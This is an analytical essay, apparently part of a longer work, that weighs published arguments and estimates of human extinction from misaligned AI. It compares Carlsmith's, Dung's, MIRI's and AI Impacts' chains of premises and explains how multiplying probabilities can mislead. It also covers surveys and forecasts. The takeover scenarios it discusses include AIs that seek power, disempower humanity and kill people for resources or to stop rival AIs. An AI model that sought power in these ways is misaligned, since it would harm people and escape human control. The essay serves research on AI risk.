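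Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and futures in which a few survivors live in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without any takeover, so the 29 per cent isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25 per cent. Their estimates of the expected share of people killed after a takeover are easier to compare. Levin's is about 89 per cent and Greenblatt's is 50 per cent.

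Levin's argument is strongest about the fighting, where a desperate resistance could turn a limited conflict into a war of extermination. It has less force against a superintelligence so far ahead that resistance hardly inconveniences it, since it could protect people with little effort if it wanted to. Part of the disagreement may also be only apparent. An average of 35 per cent deaths among the futures that avoid extinction could come from many futures with hardly any deaths and some with only a few survivors, rather than from 35 per cent of people dying in each.

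## How the premises combine into a probability of extinction

Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies if misaligned AIs seize power. The overall chance that AI causes extinction also depends on how likely such a takeover is, and several other uncertain things have to happen before one can occur. Bostrom gave no probabilities for his premises, but later writers have rearranged them into chains of steps that people can assign probabilities to.

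### Four chains of premises

The best-known version of the argument is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which has six premises and a deadline of 2070. The philosopher Leonard Dung's version has four main premises and a deadline of 2100. MIRI's also has four, but no deadline. The version with the fewest premises is *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers and collects arguments about risk.

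| Chain | Steps | Where it ends | Does it need the dependence premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | People can build powerful AI that plans; they have strong incentives to; safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones; some unsafe ones seek power; they disempower humanity; this is an existential catastrophe | Disempowerment | No |
| Dung | People can build AI capable of disempowering humanity; they build it; some of it is misaligned; it tries to disempower humanity | Disempowerment, with extinction as the most likely form | Not for disempowerment |
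| MIRI | AI won't stop at the human level; superintelligence will pursue goals; they will be the wrong goals; this will be lethal | Extinction | Yes, for two of its three motives |
| AI Impacts | Some superhuman AI will have goals; those goals will probably be as bad for people as extinction; such AI will control the future | A future as bad as extinction | No |

Only MIRI's chain of premises has to end in human extinction. It includes three motives for a superintelligence. With the first two, taking resources and building industry, people die because they depend on what the AI uses or spoils. The third, preventing people from building a rival AI, would apply even if people had nothing the AI could use.

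The same doubt applies to different premises in different versions of the argument. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed, so anyone who thinks people could defeat a hostile AI has to reject his first premise. In Carlsmith's version, the same person would object to the fifth step.

AI Impacts describes its own argument as suggestive but not watertight. It lists the objection that the argument also seems to apply to corporations, which haven't ended the world. Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, which might not be true of a corporation made up entirely of AIs. AI Impacts also points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can do better than a competent person at noughts and crosses, and nobody knows how far military strategy or persuasion resembles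 that game.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that every step in a chain happens is a product. One estimates each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have already happened:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith's figures from April 2021 show how quickly the product falls.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
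|---|---|---|
| AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that wouldn't seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive versions that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
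| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubted the fourth step partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt people to act. He doubted the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and far less severe than the loss of all human control. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the probability of each step without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. His overall estimate was 3 per cent, though he later thought it should be nearer 4.

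That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because small changes to the probability of each premise have a large effect on the combined probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Six premises at 46 per cent each give a combined probability of about 1 per cent, and six at 86 per cent each give about 40 per cent.

None of these totals is a probability of extinction, because the sixth step concerns the value of the future. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would deny that step, for example because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous, but their view has no bearing on whether people die. To estimate the probability of extinction, one has to replace the sixth step with the chance that a takeover kills everyone, which Greenblatt puts at 25 per cent. Multiplying this by Carlsmith's 5.4 per cent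 chance of disempowerment gives a 1.4 per cent chance of extinction.

A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the same method against their near certainty. On the critic's account, disaster requires five things to go wrong:

- People build superintelligent agents (90 per cent).
- Ordinary training doesn't make them safe (30 per cent).
- More sophisticated methods don't work either (30 per cent).
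- Nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss (40 per cent).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction. Even a pessimist who assigned 90 per cent to every stage would get only 59 per cent, and one who assigned 80 per cent would get about a third. The critic still considers 2.6 per cent an outrageous risk and compares it to letting a ten-year-old drive.

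### How a long chain can mislead

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such products the "multiple-stage fallacy". The main danger is that people estimate each stage separately when the stages have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that making AI safe is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three safeguards fails 90 per cent of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 10 per cent of the time. Considered alone, each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, which suggests a 12.5 per cent chance that all three fail. The true figure is

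0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 36.5 per cent

The critic means each figure to take the earlier stages into account, but Carlsmith warns that it is hard to fully imagine an earlier premise turning out to be true. If ordinary training failed to make a superintelligence safe, that would be evidence that the problem is hard and that cleverer methods would fail too. Raising the third figure from 30 to 60 per cent for this reason would double the total to 5.2 per cent.

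Arguments with more premises also tend to give lower final probabilities, because people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Ten premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 35 per cent, and twenty multiply to 12 per cent. To check for this effect, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this was a weak test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

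A chain of premises also leaves out any route to the same result that skips a step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system too simple to meet Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the more basic objection that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the better question is how it could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Framed that way, survival is the outcome that depends on many conditions. The first superintelligence might have to be safe, its owners might have to use it well, and every later developer might have to be just as careful. Multiplying the probabilities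 would then support the pessimist's case. If survival required five such conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, humanity would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving.

Which framing is better depends on whether one failure is enough to cause extinction. If a single misaligned system could overpower everyone, including all the well-behaved AIs, each new developer adds another chance of disaster. If the well-behaved AIs could contain it, several things would have to go wrong together, as in the critic's list.

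Abandoning the chain of premises also has dangers. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" contains claims about what the AI wants, whether it wins and what it does afterwards, even though it sounds like a single claim. A story can feel more believable as it gains detail, even though every added detail makes it less probable. An AI that copies itself onto rented servers, builds robot factories and heats the oceans is easier to picture than "extinction caused by AI", but it is only one way that extinction could happen. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that chains can mislead, but answers that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many parts it has. He also suspects that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

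*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* sets out five premises that lead to the killing of all humans, but explains that people who expect this base their confidence on many separate lines of evidence rather than on a neat deduction. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but the probabilities still have to be consistent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a result that requires five steps has to give those steps an average probability of about 98 per cent.

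### Estimates and what they measure

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey question asking for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also reports how a Harvard audience answered a similar question, reworded to assume that AI development goes ahead unimpeded.

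Forecasters have also studied the question. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* summarises the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
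|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | No date | Above 90% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Above 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
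| 59 people at a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | 5%, of which about 3 points from AI |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI | No date | Median between 40% and 60% |

Few of these rows measure the same thing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people learn little from a probability of extinction unless it comes with a time span. A researcher who expected humanity to lose control of AI in 2600 could have answered the undated survey question with 99 per cent. MIRI's figure applies only if governments don't act soon. Someone who accepted it, but thought there was an even chance of a policy response that removed the danger, would put the overall risk at about 45 per cent.

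The groups also differ. The Harvard audience and the people at the summit had chosen to attend events about the risk, which people who aren't worried mostly avoid. Carlsmith admits to a similar bias, since most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who share his concern. But knowing little about the subject could bias people the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts highly skilled at machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the tournament, the AI experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters. The experts may have understood AI better, or people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to study it.

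Individual estimates range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probability of "doom" given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9 per cent, by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, as 10 to 20 per cent, and by Yann LeCun, another pioneer, as below 0.01 per cent. It warns that "doom" may mean extinction, disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. MIRI quotes Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes people out within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting "the existential threat" above 50 per cent.

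The gap between the researchers' median and mean shows that a minority gave very high answers. Even a sceptic should give those answers some weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the right figure is 1 per cent, a 2 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance that it is zero. Their overall estimate should be 1.5 per cent, because the 2 per cent chance of the high figure raises the estimate more than the 8 per cent chance of zero lowers it.

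### What a poor record on AI progress implies

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check against past extinctions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

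The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys made some of the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

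This record directly affects the first step of the chains, whether people will build powerful enough AI and how soon. Treating Carlsmith's first two steps as certain, and keeping his other figures, raises his estimate from 5 per cent to about 10. If a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 per cent partly by giving superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving this century, making its arrival certain would multiply the result by five, to 1.9 per cent. That is still far below MIRI's figure.

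The correction should be larger if speed affects the later steps. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to respond to early failures. The correction should also be larger for someone who underestimated AI because they assume that dramatic change hardly ever happens, since they have probably used the same assumption to dismiss a takeover. Todd, by contrast, attributes his early errors to doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, which has little bearing on whether an AI would kill anyone.

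Being right about the speed of AI progress also doesn't make someone reliable about extinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, came closer than most forecasts of that speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. This supports the scenario's view of how fast AI improves, but doesn't test its view of what a superintelligence would want. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. That matters because an AI would need power over factories and farmland, as well as great skill at mathematics, to cause extinction.

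People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. This is a reason to distrust plausible predictions of extinction, but a weaker one than it seems, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction. If humanity survived for a few years after superintelligence arrived, that would be much better evidence. It would count heavily against a prediction of extinction within months, but only slightly against an estimate of a 5 per cent chance over a century.

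### Where people part company

People disagree widely about the probability of extinction, so it is useful to know which premises divide them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied long interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, many of them with AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the disagreements that caused the others.

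About 40 per cent of these root disagreements on existential risk were about what causes what, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun thinks it could, because people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

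These disagreements concern Bostrom's power premise and his unstated assumption that nobody stops the AI in time. Other guests argued about the goal premise. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, and some optimists answered that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals, because people design it. Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as a question of whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee.

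Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their private ones. Still, the result is fairly encouraging, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change a moral outlook. For instance, ten optimists argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which has become much harder to argue since the advances of 2026. Disputes about causes may last longer. For example, it is difficult to test safely at full scale whether good AIs could contain a bad one.

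### Routes that bypass Bostrom's premises

Refuting Bostrom's argument completely would not show that AI is safe, because AI could contribute to extinction in other ways. A person or group might deliberately use it to kill everyone, for example by engineering diseases. The AI would then need no alien goal, no reason to acquire resources and no power of its own, since people would supply the motive and give the orders.

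People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes scenarios in which people gradually hand control to AI systems as AI replaces them throughout the economy, politics and society. These scenarios end in extinction only if something like the dependence premise is also true.

Carlsmith's total excludes both kinds of case. The critic who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent gives about 8 per cent to all the other ways AI might be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. On those figures, showing that misaligned AI poses no danger would lower the estimate of total risk by only about a quarter.
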